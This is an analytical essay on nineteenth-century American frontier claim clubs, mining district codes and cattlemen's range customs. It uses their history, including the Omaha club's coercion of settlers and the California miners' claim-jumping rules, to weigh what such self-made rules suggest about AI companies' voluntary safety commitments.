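# Frontier claim clubs, mining codes and range customs as evidence about voluntary AI safety commitments

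## What were the frontier property regimes, and why compare AI commitments with them?

In the nineteenth century, farmers, gold miners and cattlemen in the United States moved onto federal land before they had any legal right to it. Courts and land offices were far away or did not exist yet, so the newcomers made their own rules about who held which piece of ground and enforced them on each other. Economists and legal scholars have studied these rules as a rare case of property rights forming without much help from a state. Since 2023, AI companies have been in a position that looks somewhat similar. They compete in a new and very valuable field, much of their work has run ahead of legislation, and they have published safety rules for themselves. How much anyone can learn about these promises from the frontier rules depends largely on what the frontier rules were for.

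### How the government meant to sell its land

The public domain was land that the federal government owned and had not yet sold or granted. It began with territory beyond the Appalachians that the original states gave up from the 1780s on. It grew with the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 and again in 1848, when the United States took California and the Southwest at the end of the war with Mexico. *Opportunity and Challenge*, a history of the Bureau of Land Management, the agency that administers much of what remains, puts the total at about 1.8 billion acres. Native nations already lived on this land. Under the Land Ordinance that Congress passed in 1785, the first step towards a sale was a treaty ending their title.

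Next, surveyors were to lay out townships six miles square and divide them into lots of one square mile, or 640 acres. An auction followed. *History of Public Land Law Development* (Gates, 1968) describes the procedure under the rules of 1800. An official called out each tract, sold it to the highest bidder, and passed quickly over land that drew no bids. A sale could last three weeks or longer. Afterwards, anyone could buy any amount of the unsold land at the minimum price.

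Congress wanted revenue to pay its war debts. In 1785 it set a minimum price of $1 an acre, but buyers could pay in depreciated government securities, which Gates estimates cut the real price to a few pennies. The minimum rose to $2 in 1796. From 1820 it was $1.25, and buyers had to pay in full on the day of sale. The smallest tract was 80 acres, so the cheapest farm cost $100 in cash. Bidding could push the price far higher. In the land boom after the War of 1812, prime cotton land in parts of the South sold for as much as $78 an acre.

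The plan required people to wait, but they didn't. Survey crews began in the fall of 1785, and two years later they had finished only four of the first seven ranges, or rows of townships. Southern families had long chosen land that suited them and worked out the boundaries afterwards. A settler who occupied public land without legal title was called a squatter. He risked losing the land at auction, and any cabin he built or fields he cleared before the sale made it more attractive to other bidders. Pioneer settlers "detested the public auction", Gates writes, and they petitioned the President and the land commissioner to postpone sales, citing low prices and scarce money.

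In 1804 Congress threatened squatters in the Louisiana territory with fines of up to $1,000 and a year in prison, and Gates notes that it also authorized the use of the army to eject them. It passed another act against squatting in 1807. Over the next thirty years it forgave people who had broken these laws, passing 39 special acts by 1837, by Gates's count. These acts gave squatters preemption, a settler's legal right to buy occupied public land at a fixed price before others could bid for it. Congress made the right permanent in 1841. This was ratification, meaning a government's adoption of an informal rule as enforceable law. Libecap (2018), in *Property Rights to Frontier Land and Minerals*, concludes that the government's inability to police squatting, together with growing political demand for free land, undermined the aim of raising revenue.

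California had even less law. James Marshall found gold there on 24 January 1848. Nineteen days later the American military commander, Colonel Richard Mason, evidently unaware of the find, abolished the Mexican mining laws and put nothing in their place. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright 2012) explains that the federal government had by then also dismantled its system for leasing mineral land, after years of evasion by miners and smelters in the Midwest. More than 100,000 people travelled overland to California between 1848 and 1850, and at least 75,000 more arrived by sea in 1849 and 1850. Congress did not pass a mining law until 1866.

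### Clubs, districts and ranges

Midwestern squatters formed claim clubs, associations that recorded their members' claims and defended them against rivals. A claim was a marked piece of land that a person asserted the right to hold or work under local rules. Looser understandings among neighbours came first, but between 1824 and 1836, Gates writes, the clubs became regular institutions with constitutions, officers and committees to arbitrate disputes. Members wanted protection against intruders, the freedom to sell their claims, and the chance to buy their land at the government's minimum price when it came up for sale. Murtazashvili (2013), in *The Political Economy of the American Frontier*, extends "claim club" to squatters' informal governments in mining, logging and ranching, while Gates keeps the term for land settlers, which is the usual sense.

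Gold miners organized by mining district, an area whose miners met to adopt rules binding everyone who mined there, including later arrivals. The written rules were the district's mining code. According to Libecap, well over 600 camps across the West had such bylaws. Clay and Wright find that the typical code resembled a claim club's agreement quite closely. Both set the size of claims, the way to mark, register and transfer them, and a procedure for disputes. But a miner's hold on his claim was weaker than legend suggests. *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (McDowell 2012) describes the earliest claims as "barely more than use rights". The codes also allowed claim jumping, which meant taking over a claim on the grounds that its holder had abandoned it or broken the rules for keeping it.

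Cattlemen on the Plains grazed their herds on the open range, unfenced public land where many owners' cattle mingled, so their claims were harder to mark out. Each asserted a range right, a customary right to graze a particular stretch without holding title to it. The economist Terry Anderson told an interviewer in Doherty's *Mild, Mild West* that before barbed wire, cattlemen's associations kept cowboys in camps along the lines between customary ranges to hold the cattle in and keep rustlers out. Small groups of owners were forming protective associations and hiring stock detectives as early as 1868.

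### What AI companies promise, and to whom

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise about safety that an AI company makes without being legally required to. A company might promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to let outside experts examine it. Some promises take the form of a frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a company names the AI capabilities it considers dangerous and sets out what it will do if a model reaches them. Claim clubs are a natural comparison because in both cases competitors who understand the situation better than any official write rules for themselves before there is a law, and may hope that the eventual law will resemble their rules.

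The main difficulty with the comparison is that the rules serve different people. Squatters, miners and cattlemen used theirs mostly to settle who held what among rivals, while AI safety promises are meant to protect everyone outside the companies that make them.

This changes who has a reason to keep the rule. A squatter who left his neighbour's claim alone benefited because the neighbour left his alone too. An AI company that delays a release to run more tests bears the burden of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the industry. Defection, which means breaking a shared rule for private gain while others keep it, also harms different people in the two settings. A man whose claim a stranger had seized would notice, and he could call on fellow members for help. A skipped safety test mostly endangers outsiders, people affected by a group's rules who have no voice in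 making them, and they may never learn that the company skipped it. This argument is reasoning about incentives, not a finding from historians or from studies of AI companies. It can be pushed too far, because AI companies have some shared interest in avoiding a disaster that would turn the public against all of them.

Frontier rules did affect outsiders, though, and that part of the precedent is not encouraging. When claim-club members kept rival bidders away from an auction, the federal treasury lost the higher price that competition might have brought. In his review of Murtazashvili's book, the economic historian Stanley Engerman singled out its analysis of how the clubs lowered what buyers paid for government land. The treasury is an imperfect stand-in for the general public, since many people thought a poor farmer deserved his land at $1.25, but it was an outsider, and the clubs succeeded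 partly at its expense. Competitors can therefore keep their commitments to one another without helping third parties.

### Two readings of the frontier

AI companies and their critics both use the word "frontier", and some people object to its associations. In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2024) treat the American frontier as a warning. They argue that land grabs and gold rushes gave people a "permission structure" for imperialism and exploitation, in which the promise of open territory made it respectable to take what belonged to others. They draw on the New Western History, a school of historians who from the 1980s described the racial and class dynamics of the frontier. Frederick Jackson Turner had told the same story in 1893 as the making of American democracy.

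Sanders and Schneier compare AI companies to California's miners, who trespassed on public land and still got to keep private claims to the minerals, and even to use the water. On their account, AI companies have treated other people's data similarly, training models on copyrighted work with untested legal justification and hoping that the courts can't keep up. They also point to the dozens of Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, much of it violent or sexual. By early 2024, they thought Congress's failure to legislate had left American AI looking like "the Wild West".

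Sanders and Schneier concede that a race to build AI products is not the same as the gold rush, and their essay is more advocacy than history. They describe miners breaking the law and getting away with it, but they don't discuss the codes the miners wrote, so they never ask whether such rules restrained anyone.

Anderson and his fellow economist P. J. Hill based their whole case on those rules. In a 1979 paper, which Mises Daily reprinted as *The Not So Wild, Wild West*, they studied land clubs, cattlemen's associations, mining camps and wagon trains between 1830 and 1900, and concluded that order could survive where no government held a monopoly on force. In their account, people mostly arrived with shared ideas about property, so "I was here first" counted for more than "I am stronger", and they soon found that arbitration left them better off than fighting. Travellers on the overland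 trail who ran out of food begged, borrowed or turned back, and seldom robbed their neighbours. Five Kansas cattle towns with reputations for violence recorded a total of 45 homicides from 1870 to 1885.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since these were small towns and a low count of killings need not mean a low rate. But other scholars support the broader thesis. Morriss (2005), in *Hayek & Cowboys*, finds that customary law flourished in the West because state legal systems were absent from large parts of it for so long. The case looks weakest for the range. In a mostly admiring review of Anderson and Hill's 2004 book for the Independent Institute, the economist Lee Alston accepts that ranchers and homesteaders seldom fought, but says this was because homesteaders knew ranchers were better at violence. In Wyoming, peace broke down completely in the Johnson County War of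 1892, which *High Noon On the Western Range* explains as a clash between systems of property rights.

Anderson and Hill acknowledged that government agencies were "always lurking in the background", and they confined their study to the "nonindigenous, white population". That restriction makes their orderly West easier to reconcile with Sanders and Schneier's predatory one, because settlers could deal fairly with each other over land that other people had lost. The two accounts mainly disagree about blame. Sanders and Schneier see dispossession as part of the frontier project from the beginning, while Anderson, in the interview with Doherty, says that trade between settlers and Indians gave way to war when the federal government caught up.

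The scholars of frontier institutions, including Anderson and Hill, were not writing about AI. Gates published in 1968, Clay and Wright in 2012, and Murtazashvili in 2013, all before companies made the safety promises now being compared with frontier institutions. Every conclusion about AI companies drawn from claim clubs is therefore an inference that needs its own argument. Anderson and Hill did apply their conclusions beyond the frontier, in a closing chapter that recommends clearer property rights for developing countries. Alston had a reservation even about this, though the subject was still land and houses. He argued that existing arrangements usually last because politically influential people gain from them, and that reformers in poor countries face more resistance than the people who built institutions on the American frontier did.

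## How did land claim clubs protect squatters who had no title?

The Omaha claim club left detailed rules for guarding its members' land before the government sold it and for controlling the bidding at the sale. The club later became notorious for how it enforced these rules.

In March 1854 the Omaha, Otoe and Missouri tribes signed treaties giving up most of eastern Nebraska, and in May Congress opened the territory to white settlement. A settler's claim had no legal standing until surveyors had measured the land and the government had opened a land office, according to History Nebraska's archive guide *Bellevue Settlers Club (Bellevue, Neb.)*. The government did not sign contracts for detailed surveys around Omaha until October 1855. More than a year earlier, on 22 July 1854, a group of settlers had met under a "lone tree" at the ferry landing and founded the Omaha Township Claim Association.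 *History of Nebraska* reprints the laws they passed that day.

### Holding a claim before the sale

Anyone who supported a family or acted for himself could join the club, as long as he lived in Nebraska or disclaimed any other residence, and acted with the majority. A member could hold up to 320 acres, in one piece or two, with no more than 80 acres of timber. He had to stake the boundaries and blaze trees along them clearly enough that a person used to tracing lines could follow them. He then had to build a claim pen, a small log enclosure "four rounds high", in a conspicuous place. The pen held the land for thirty days, after which he had to put up a house.

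Other clubs set different terms. The best known, in Johnson County, Iowa, allowed 480 acres when it organized in March 1839, according to *History of Public Land Law Development*. Most clubs also expected members to keep doing some work on the land. In May 1856 the Omaha club told members to make $50 worth of improvements and to "begin tomorrow".

The Omaha meeting elected a judge, a clerk, a recorder and a sheriff for six-month terms. The recorder charged fifty cents to enter a claim's boundaries or a sale in the club's books. A member who sold his claim gave the buyer a quitclaim deed, which suited sellers without title because it passes on whatever right the seller has without promising that the right is valid. Such sales were common in eastern Iowa, where, as Gates describes, rising prices tempted the earliest pioneers to sell and start again further west.

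When two members claimed the same land and couldn't settle the dispute themselves, each chose an arbitrator and those two chose a third. The three heard testimony and argument, then gave the winner a written certificate and filed a copy with the recorder. If the loser refused to give way, the sheriff could call out the whole club to remove him. A member who ignored the sheriff's call without a good excuse lost all right to the club's protection. This penalty was easy to impose, and it probably mattered a great deal to a man with no other defence for his farm.

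The founders also used the club to protect their own interests. At the same meeting they confirmed the ferry company's claim to the site of the future city, and their resolution named the neighbouring claims that formed its boundaries. Holders of those claims included A. D. Jones and M. C. Gaylord, whom the founders then elected judge and recorder.

### Auction day

An outsider could undo all of this work by outbidding the squatter at the sale. Gates reports that an estimated 20,000 squatters were waiting to buy their land when Iowa held its first sales, in 1838 and 1839, and that capitalists came hoping to invest in land or lend the settlers money. Clubs formed as soon as the government announced the sales. By 1841 Iowa had at least 18, usually one per township.

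Delegates from the clubs at Omaha, Bellevue and Florence wrote a plan for their own land sale. Each club would elect one man to bid for all the land within its limits. The members would attend "en masse", stay from the opening to the close, and protect their bidder "to any extremity if necessary" while he bought at $1.25 an acre. Under the Omaha club's rules, each claimant supplied the money for his own land. Afterwards the members would deed pieces of land to one another, because the government sold land in rectangles and the members' older boundaries often ran across them.

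Suppose a member held 320 acres, the most Omaha allowed. At the minimum price, he owed the government $400. If an outsider was willing to bid $3 an acre, the squatter would have to find at least $960 in cash or lose his house and fields. If the club kept the outsider from bidding, the squatter would pay $400 and the Treasury would receive $560 less. Even $400 was hard to raise. Joseph Dyson, who ran for delegate to Congress from Nebraska in 1854, put the usual interest rate on loans to buy land at forty or fifty per cent a year. At forty per cent, a man who borrowed the whole price would owe $160 a year in interest on $400, and $384 on $960.

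Murtazashvili argues in *The Distributive Politics of Squatters’ Rights*, a chapter of his 2013 book, that a bidding ring like this needs organization. Members had to avoid bidding against each other, and outsiders had to believe that a bid would get them hurt. Confronting an outsider was dangerous because he might be armed or have friends nearby, so every squatter had a reason to stay at home and let his neighbours do it. The clubs could punish members who did this. Murtazashvili adds that written rules probably also helped, since members could see in advance what they had all agreed to defend.

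He finds the effect in federal sales figures, which show that the government sold about 50 million acres between 1828 and 1838 at an average close to the minimum price of $1.25 an acre. He calculates that if the land was worth $5 an acre, squatters captured over $300 million, but a saving of $3.75 an acre on 50 million acres comes to about $190 million. The low average is also weaker evidence of rigged bidding than he suggests. Land left over from the auctions sold at the minimum anyway, so the average would have been fairly low without any clubs. He concedes that nobody can measure the loss precisely. Gates agrees with him on the broader point, concluding that the West had "frustrated the will of Congress" by preventing competition at the auctions.

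### Farmers or speculators?

Early historians admired the clubs. Benjamin Shambaugh, a professor in Iowa, published the Johnson County club's records in 1894, estimated that territorial Iowa had more than 100 such clubs, and presented them as a symbol of frontier democracy. In 1958 another Iowa historian, Allan Bogue, checked this account in *The Iowa Claim Clubs*. Robert Swierenga describes Bogue's work in *The Fort Dodge Claim Club, 1855-1856*, which combines a historian's introduction with a letter by Charles Richards, a lawyer who observed the club.

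Bogue could confirm only 26 clubs. Registers survived for three, at Fort Dodge and in Johnson and Poweshiek counties, and he compared each man's transactions in them with county land records. Members claimed more than the 160 acres that federal law allowed, traded claims freely, and seldom completed a purchase when the land office opened.

At Fort Dodge, 255 members registered more than 83,000 acres, an average of about 320 acres each, the club's maximum. They had to make improvements worth at least $10 a month, but they didn't have to live on the land. Local agents filed claims for people who lived elsewhere, and one resident filed for six people. More than one member in five sold all or part of his claim before the government's sale. Only 68 of the 255 bought any of their claimed land from the government.

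The other 187 were not necessarily speculators. Some of them may have run out of money, or sold to farmers who did settle. The registers of three clubs are also a small sample, and the Fort Dodge club formed late, in a town full of land agents. Gates thinks that most settlers speculated a little. A pioneer might claim two or three quarter sections, farm one and hope to sell the others, so dividing members into honest farmers and speculators is partly artificial. But Bogue also found members turning out on behalf of speculators to stop farmers from filing on vacant land, and he concluded that speculators often used the clubs to extract payments from latecomers.

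Richards gives the example of two settlers named Busey and Carr, who arrived at Fort Dodge with their families and livestock in the spring of 1856. They found no houses or fields on most of the land along the rivers, and asked Richards whether the club's claims to it were legal. He explained the law and warned them that it would be dangerous to settle there. They settled anyway, on two quarter sections just across the river from the town, and the land office accepted their filings over the objections of the club's attorney.

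The club ordered them to leave. When they stayed, nearly all its members marched across the river. Carr and his wife stood in the door of their cabin with guns, and he promised to shoot the first man who came inside his fence. The committee reported that he meant it. The crowd then surrounded Busey's cabin, drew him into conversation until they were close enough to seize him, and tarred, feathered and whipped him. Many members disapproved and left the club. A grand jury indicted four of the leaders, and a court convicted them, but the judge imposed only a nominal fine.

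Richards was Carr's lawyer and wrote from memory forty years later, so his letter is not neutral. Still, the register matches his description of a club run by men who never meant to live on their claims. The editor who asked him for the letter in 1896 never printed it. Swierenga suspects that it contradicted the democratic story that Shambaugh and others were then telling.

### Small governments

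Economists often explain property on the frontier as spontaneous order, a pattern that grows out of people's separate choices without anyone designing or enforcing it. Their usual example is first possession, the "I was here first" rule, which newcomers respect because taking a claim would probably mean a fight. Murtazashvili accepts that this was enough at the beginning, but argues that it weakened as squatters became more numerous, their enterprises grew and conflicts with outsiders began. People then deliberately set up organizations with officers and punishments, which he describes as "governments arising within the state". Murtazashvili and Murtazashvili's later paper, *Bandits Within the State*, places this change early in the development of every major frontier industry.

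The Omaha rules fit his description. The association had a defined territory, a method of trying cases, a recording office that charged fees, and a sheriff who could call up every member. In their Mises Daily paper, Anderson and Hill often declined to call such agencies governments because the agencies had no legal monopoly.

This disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters more whether people could refuse the club's authority. Members could leave, and many did at Fort Dodge after the attack on Busey. But Busey was a newcomer who had not agreed to any of the club's rules, and its members whipped him for breaking them. This makes it hard to describe the club as a private service for people who chose to join.

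Murtazashvili also rejects the favourable view that many economists take of the clubs. He thinks a competitive auction was the efficient way to distribute public land, since it would give the land to whoever valued it most and raise money for roads and defence. He calls the clubs rent-seeking, meaning that they gained by taking wealth from the government rather than creating any. This reasoning works only if people could bid what the land was worth to them. He acknowledges that auctions can fail when farmers can't borrow, and at the interest rates Dyson quoted, many of them probably couldn't. Being unable to borrow is a respectable defence for a poor man who wanted one farm, but a much weaker one for a land agent holding 320 acres that he had no plans to live on.

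### Force at Omaha

A member of the Omaha club could claim 320 acres, but the Preemption Act of 1841 covered at most 160 acres of surveyed land, so at least half of a 320-acre claim depended entirely on the club. Even law-abiding newcomers were a threat, because the same act let them file at the land office on any quarter section that a member had claimed but not legally secured.

By 1856 the club had a "Captain of Regulators" to deal with intruders. On paper, his men were to propose arbitration first and, if that failed, remove the intruder "carefully and quietly". That May four men put up a cabin and the foundations of three more near the edge of town, and the captain promptly had everything demolished. According to *History of Nebraska*, the four intended to take 160 acres each, worth at least $15,000 in all. At the government's minimum price, those 640 acres would have cost $800.

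In July the club decided that if anyone used the preemption law to file on a member's land, the regulators would make him sign a bond promising to deed it to the member, or else "leave the country". Delegates from the county's clubs also declared that they would no longer recognize lawsuits over claims.

A settler named Baker gave in to the club and later took his case to the U.S. Supreme Court. According to the Court's opinion in *Baker v. Morton*, he built a house on a quarter section near Omaha in the spring of 1857 and entered the land under the preemption laws on 10 August. Roswell Pierce, an influential member of the club, claimed the same land under its rules. He came to the house with other members and threatened to have Baker hanged or drowned. Baker signed the land over to Pierce without payment on the day he acquired his title. Pierce let him stay on under a kind of lease.

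The official report describes a club of 100 to 200 men who kept order with "revolvers, guns, bayonets, ropes, and other appliances". They burned settlers' cabins and marched the owners to the land office under armed guard to withdraw their applications. If a man refused, they tied a rope around his neck and threw him into the Missouri River repeatedly until he agreed to "abide the law of the land". A settler could expect little help from officials, because the county sheriff, the mayor, the secretary of the territory and both officers of the land office held high positions in the club.

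Baker sued in 1860. By then Pierce had borrowed $5,000 from Morton, a New York banker, and failed to repay all of it, so Morton was pursuing the land to recover the debt. The lower courts dismissed Baker's case, but the Supreme Court reversed them. Justice Clifford wrote that a contract requires consent and that a man who signs in fear of his life has not consented, so the deed was void. Morton had lent his money honestly, but his judgment could reach only property that Pierce rightfully owned, and this land had never been his. The case belongs to the court's December 1870 term, and Ballotpedia's *Baker v. Morton* dates the 7–0 ruling to 3 April 1871, by which time Baker had waited more than thirteen years.

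Pierce never appeared to defend himself and Morton said he had no knowledge of the threats, so the court did not hear the club's side from anyone who had been there. *Andreas' History of the State of Nebraska* reports that A. D. Jones, the club's first judge, blamed the outrages on separate "special" clubs and a later set of "semi-desperadoes". It also gives two versions of the best-known case. In one, club members cut a hole in the river ice and plunged an Irishman named Callahan through it three times until he gave up his land. In the other, Callahan was a hired man who had tried to steal the claim his employer was paying him to occupy. Jones may be right about some of the incidents, but the main club's own resolutions threatened preemptors with expulsion, so it is hard to clear the club of responsibility for what happened to Baker.

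### Why the clubs held together, and why they ended

The Omaha association claimed authority over an area about six miles square, small enough that members could know one another and would easily have noticed a man who failed to answer the sheriff's call. Members also knew that the danger would come on the day of the sale, when all of them would need help. The government normally auctioned a district's land within a few weeks, so nobody got his title long before his neighbours and lost interest in theirs. Preemption weakened that arrangement by letting one person secure his land early and alone, which may be part of the reason the Omaha club reacted to it so violently.

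Once members had legal title, the ordinary courts would protect their land, and they had little need for the club. According to Encyclopedia Dubuque, most clubs lasted only a few years, until federal officials took control. *Omaha Illustrated* says that nobody needed them after the land office opened. At Fort Dodge, however, the club's register stops in June 1856, after 23 months, and Richards dates the club's collapse to the trial of its leaders. After the trial, he recalled, the members who really intended to live on their claims moved onto them at once and made the improvements the law required.

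## How did California's mining districts make rules, and how secure were the claims?

While claim-club members were waiting for a sale at which they could buy their farms, California's gold miners had no such prospect, because the government offered no title to mineral land. Most of them didn't want to own the ground anyway, only to take out the gold and move on. Their rules protected a claim only while somebody was working it, and scholars still disagree about whether that made it secure property.

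### No law and few soldiers

Under Mexican rule, a man who wanted mineral rights in California sent the local official a written request and a rough map. He then had to work the property regularly to keep it (Umbeck, *The California Gold Rush*, 1977). Colonel Mason's order ended this system. Clay and Wright think he meant to protect landowners, because Mexican law let prospectors claim the minerals under other people's land (chapter in Cole and Ostrom, *Property in Land and Other Resources*, 2012).

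The miners were legally trespassers, and the President could evict them under the act of 1807. But Mason had very few soldiers to carry out evictions. Umbeck puts the number in California at about 1,059 in April 1847 and about 660 in 1848. Mason had discharged some of the missing men when the war ended. Soldiers earned $7 a month, and many had deserted for the gold fields. Mason threatened to arrest miners for trespass unless they helped him catch deserters, but the threat failed.

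John Sutter, who owned the sawmill where Marshall found the gold, tried to secure the site for himself. In early February he sent a man to ask Mason for a preemption right. Mason refused, saying that California was still Mexican territory and he had no power to grant land there. Sutter had also agreed to pay the local Indians $200 a year in goods to respect his property, and based on that agreement he asked miners for up to half their gold. Some paid. He later reduced his share to a third. The practice ended in the summer of 1848, when a party from Oregon refused to pay anything.

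### From a hole to a code

Early miners could usually avoid a quarrel by moving. Mason estimated that there were 4,000 miners in July 1848, and within six months of Marshall's find the known gold fields covered more than 10,000 square miles. But miners crowded together where the ground was rich. Walter Colton, who published a memoir of his three years in California, saw a man strike gold while digging a hole for a tent pole, and some forty men were soon digging with picks around him.

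Miners shared gold in small partnerships before anyone divided the land. A cradle, a rocking box that washed gold out of dirt, worked best with two to four men, who usually split the take evenly. But a man could keep any nugget over half an ounce that he found before the dirt reached the cradle. Umbeck argues that because such a nugget was worth at least $8 and easy to hide, this rule saved the partners the trouble of watching each other.

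Umbeck found no agreement from 1848 that gave one man the exclusive right to a piece of ground, but miners seem to have recognized some rights without any agreement. McDowell describes two partners who took $398 from a hole on their last day in the mines and then sold the right to it for $150. The buyer is unlikely to have paid that if anyone else could have dug there too.

That same year, it became customary for a miner to keep his hole as long as he left his tools in it. Nobody recorded how the custom began. McDowell suspects it was a way of respecting work already done, since in some places a man had to dig twelve feet down to find anything worth having and would not have put up with a stranger joining him at the bottom. Claims were also starting to cover an area of ground rather than a single hole. By September 1849 the miner Felix Wierzbicki was describing a space of four to ten feet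 for each digger, depending on how rich and crowded the diggings were.

Nearly 40,000 people landed at San Francisco in 1849, and the informal custom came under strain. One forty-niner described how his camp got its first rules. For about a week each man dug where he liked. Then two men digging near each other argued about the size of claims, and friends of the one who felt wronged went round the camp asking for a meeting. The miners, who by then numbered fifty or more, elected a chairman, fixed the boundaries of a district about three miles by two, and allowed each man a claim of a set size. The first codes set this at ten to fifteen feet square, roughly the size of the old holes.

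These meetings were generally open to men without claims, which could hurt those who had them. On one river bar, the first arrivals had taken generous claims, and a much larger crowd followed. The miners met and voted to cut claims to forty feet. They then registered everyone by date of arrival and let them choose in that order until the ground ran out. The original holders had to accept the result, and many of the latecomers still got nothing.

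Lawyers who knew the codes traced much of them to Spanish and Mexican law, although later writers celebrated the districts as American frontier democracy. Henry Halleck wrote in 1860 that the miners had mostly adopted the main principles of that law, under which a miner gained title by discovering a deposit and kept it by working it. Gregory Yale, in an 1867 treatise on mining claims, attributed the forfeiture of idle claims directly to Spain's mining ordinances for its American colonies. Mexicans did not dominate the early meetings, but Clay and Wright think they had more influence than their numbers suggest because they knew more about mining. The Americans also had their own model in preemption. Even so, the miners had brought back the central rule of the Mexican system that Mason had abolished, without the officials who used to run it.

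### What the codes contained

Clay and Wright collected codes from 147 districts, written between 1849 and 1880, and estimate that these are about 30 per cent of all the codes that ever existed. They looked most closely at the 52 written from 1850 to 1852.

| Provision | Codes containing it, of 52 |
|---|---|
| Size of a claim | 52 |
| Number of claims a miner could hold by occupying them | 47 |
| Work requirement | 42 |
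| A recorder to keep the register | 42 |
| Sale or transfer | 36 |
| Settlement of disputes | 24 |
| Definition of an abandoned claim | 4 |
| How to change the rules | 1 |

Four-fifths of these codes required a miner to work his claim, but only four codes defined abandonment, which a claim holder and a jumper were likely to argue about. Clay and Wright think the codes merely supplemented customs that everyone in the diggings already knew. That is plausible and would explain why judges later consulted custom as well as the written rules, but relying on unwritten custom also left a good deal to argue over. The collection of codes is incomplete because many districts never wrote down their first rules and, according to Umbeck, most of the earliest written ones burned in mining-town fires.

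Some districts set more exact work requirements. *The Extralegal Origins of First Possession* (Kanazawa 2006) draws on 128 mining codes from 1850 to 1867. In 1852 the Springfield district required a miner to be on his claim at least one day in three during the mining season. In 1853 Jamestown required a miner to dig a ditch a foot wide and a foot deep within three days of staking his claim.

Miners found ways around the limit on the number of claims. A company could register claims for partners who did not exist and, if anyone asked, say they were away on errands. The Warren Hill district told its recorder to refuse a claim for an absent partner unless the man registering it swore that the partnership was real. McDowell concludes that this limit was the only rule that evasion seriously weakened.

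A recorder could also favour his friends. *Mining Camp Democracy* (Limbaugh, 2022) studies claim registers from Idaho and Montana in the 1860s and warns that the codes there were guidelines and don't reliably show what people did. At Bannack, Montana, the recorder entered 44 claims for the governor's niece on veins where the governor also held claims, though her diary suggests that she was more interested in teaching school than in mining.

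### How a miner lost his claim

On 30 December 1850, the Gold Mountain district in Nevada County passed a code that let miners leave their claims for the winter. Until 1 April, a miner did not have to work his claim or even leave his tools on it, but from then on he had to be there. The code also set stiff penalties for anyone who took another man's tools without permission or threw dirt on his ground.

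The miners revised the code in 1851. A miner now had to record his claim by October or forfeit it, even if he had worked it all summer. He also had to mark it with a centre stake two feet long, three and a half inches wide and an inch thick, and drive at least half of it into the ground. Clay and Wright take the change as a sign that influence in the district had shifted away from claim holders.

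The 1856 code from Kelsey, which Umbeck prints in full, set more conditions for keeping a claim. A miner had five days to record a new claim. If he had held it through the dry season, he had to start work within ten days after there was enough water to wash the dirt. After that, he lost the claim if he stayed away for more than five days, unless he was ill or it was between July and the end of October. A buyer also forfeited a claim if he did not have the recorder enter the transfer, for fifty cents.

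If a holder broke the rules, another miner could lawfully jump his claim, and Clay and Wright call this the most common way of acquiring one. To get the ground back, the previous holder had to show that he had kept up the required work, not just that he had been there first. A miner named Pringle Shaw wrote that he and his partner decided to jump a claim whose holder was known to have three or four in the district. They were fairly confident of keeping it because miners disliked monopoly.

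### Contracts, fairness or a race

Umbeck treated the codes as contracts that secured property, and his theory begins with the waste caused by open access. When anyone may dig on a gravel bar, each additional miner eventually lowers the average take. Men keep coming as long as that average is better than what they could earn elsewhere, so they end up earning no more than an ordinary wage, and the extra value of the gold is lost to crowding and haste. The miners could save that value by excluding some people, but they would have to negotiate a division of the ground and then guard it.

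Umbeck assumed that these costs rise with the value of the land, but more slowly than that value. In the simplest version, if the land is worth V, the costs are F + cV, where F is the fixed cost of getting everyone to agree and c is less than one. Exclusive claims are worth having once V is greater than F/(1 − c). If F were $100 and c were a half, miners would start dividing up land when it was worth more than $200. On this account, the crowds of 1849 made gold land so scarce that its value passed the threshold, and written codes followed.

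This explains when miners would divide the ground, but not how much each would get. According to the summary in *Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement* (Kimbrough 2011), Umbeck argued in a 1981 book that miners agreed to give each man about as much as he could have won by fighting. Men who were equally good at fighting would get equally valuable claims, so claims would be smaller on rich ground. The vote on the crowded river bar fits this quite well, since the majority would probably also have won a gunfight. But McDowell objects that Americans almost never fought each other over claims, although they did use force to drive out other groups. Guns also undermine the calculation, because a man who fought for more land risked losing his life as well as a few hours of digging.

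Umbeck's evidence that holders felt secure is harder to dismiss. Miners spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ditches and sluices that might not pay for months or years, and some bought rich claims for thousands. Congress began to offer full title in 1866, but by the end of 1867 miners had obtained it for only four claims. Umbeck infers that they felt safe enough without it. He may be right, but some of the claims may not have been worth the fee. Two-thirds of his codes also date from after the gold rush, which historians usually say ended in 1851 or 1852. By 1857 some districts allowed claims of 10,000 square yards, many of them too poor to repay the cost of water. Few people wanted such ground, so the security of those claims is weak evidence of how secure claims were during the rush.

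Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, argued that earlier accounts had left out culture. Strangers who need to agree on a rule often settle on one that each expects the others to find obvious, which game theorists call a focal point. The miners shared several, including equality, respect for property and reward in proportion to work. These led them to adopt majority rule, elected officials, jury trials and "first come, first served". They were willing to defend rules they thought fair.

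McDowell doubts that a shared sense of fairness can explain the specific rules miners chose. People back East thought it fair for an owner to buy as much land as he liked and leave it idle, yet the miners adopted nearly the opposite rule. A shared sense of fairness may well have helped newcomers accept a code once it existed, but it is too vague to establish that a man should lose his claim after five days' absence.

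Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law*, start from the economics of searching for gold. Unlike a farmer, who improved one piece of land and hoped to keep it, a miner usually dug just long enough to find out that his claim was poor, then looked for a better one. He therefore cared about getting his next claim as well as keeping his present one. Clay and Wright find that the codes dealt with claim jumpers as much as with claim holders. Seven of the nine articles in the September 1851 code for Poverty Hill and two neighbouring camps restricted what a holder could do.

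They illustrate the argument with a simple game-theoretic model. Kimbrough describes its result as an equilibrium in which men jump claims, bystanders do not intervene, and no miner could do better by changing only his own behaviour. The result depends on gold being unevenly spread. Suppose, for illustration, that one claim in twenty is rich. If staking a claim secured it for good, a fast traveller could stake twenty and expect to own one rich claim, and the men behind him would find the ground taken. If he could keep only the claim he was working, he would have to pick one, with a 5 per cent chance that it is rich, and the other nineteen would stay open.

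Suppose a stranger is thinking of jumping a miner's idle claim. Other miners have little reason to help drive him off. They would lose time and might get hurt, and they would strengthen a rule that could stop them from taking an idle claim themselves next month. The stranger therefore risks jumping the claim, and every holder learns to stay on his claim.

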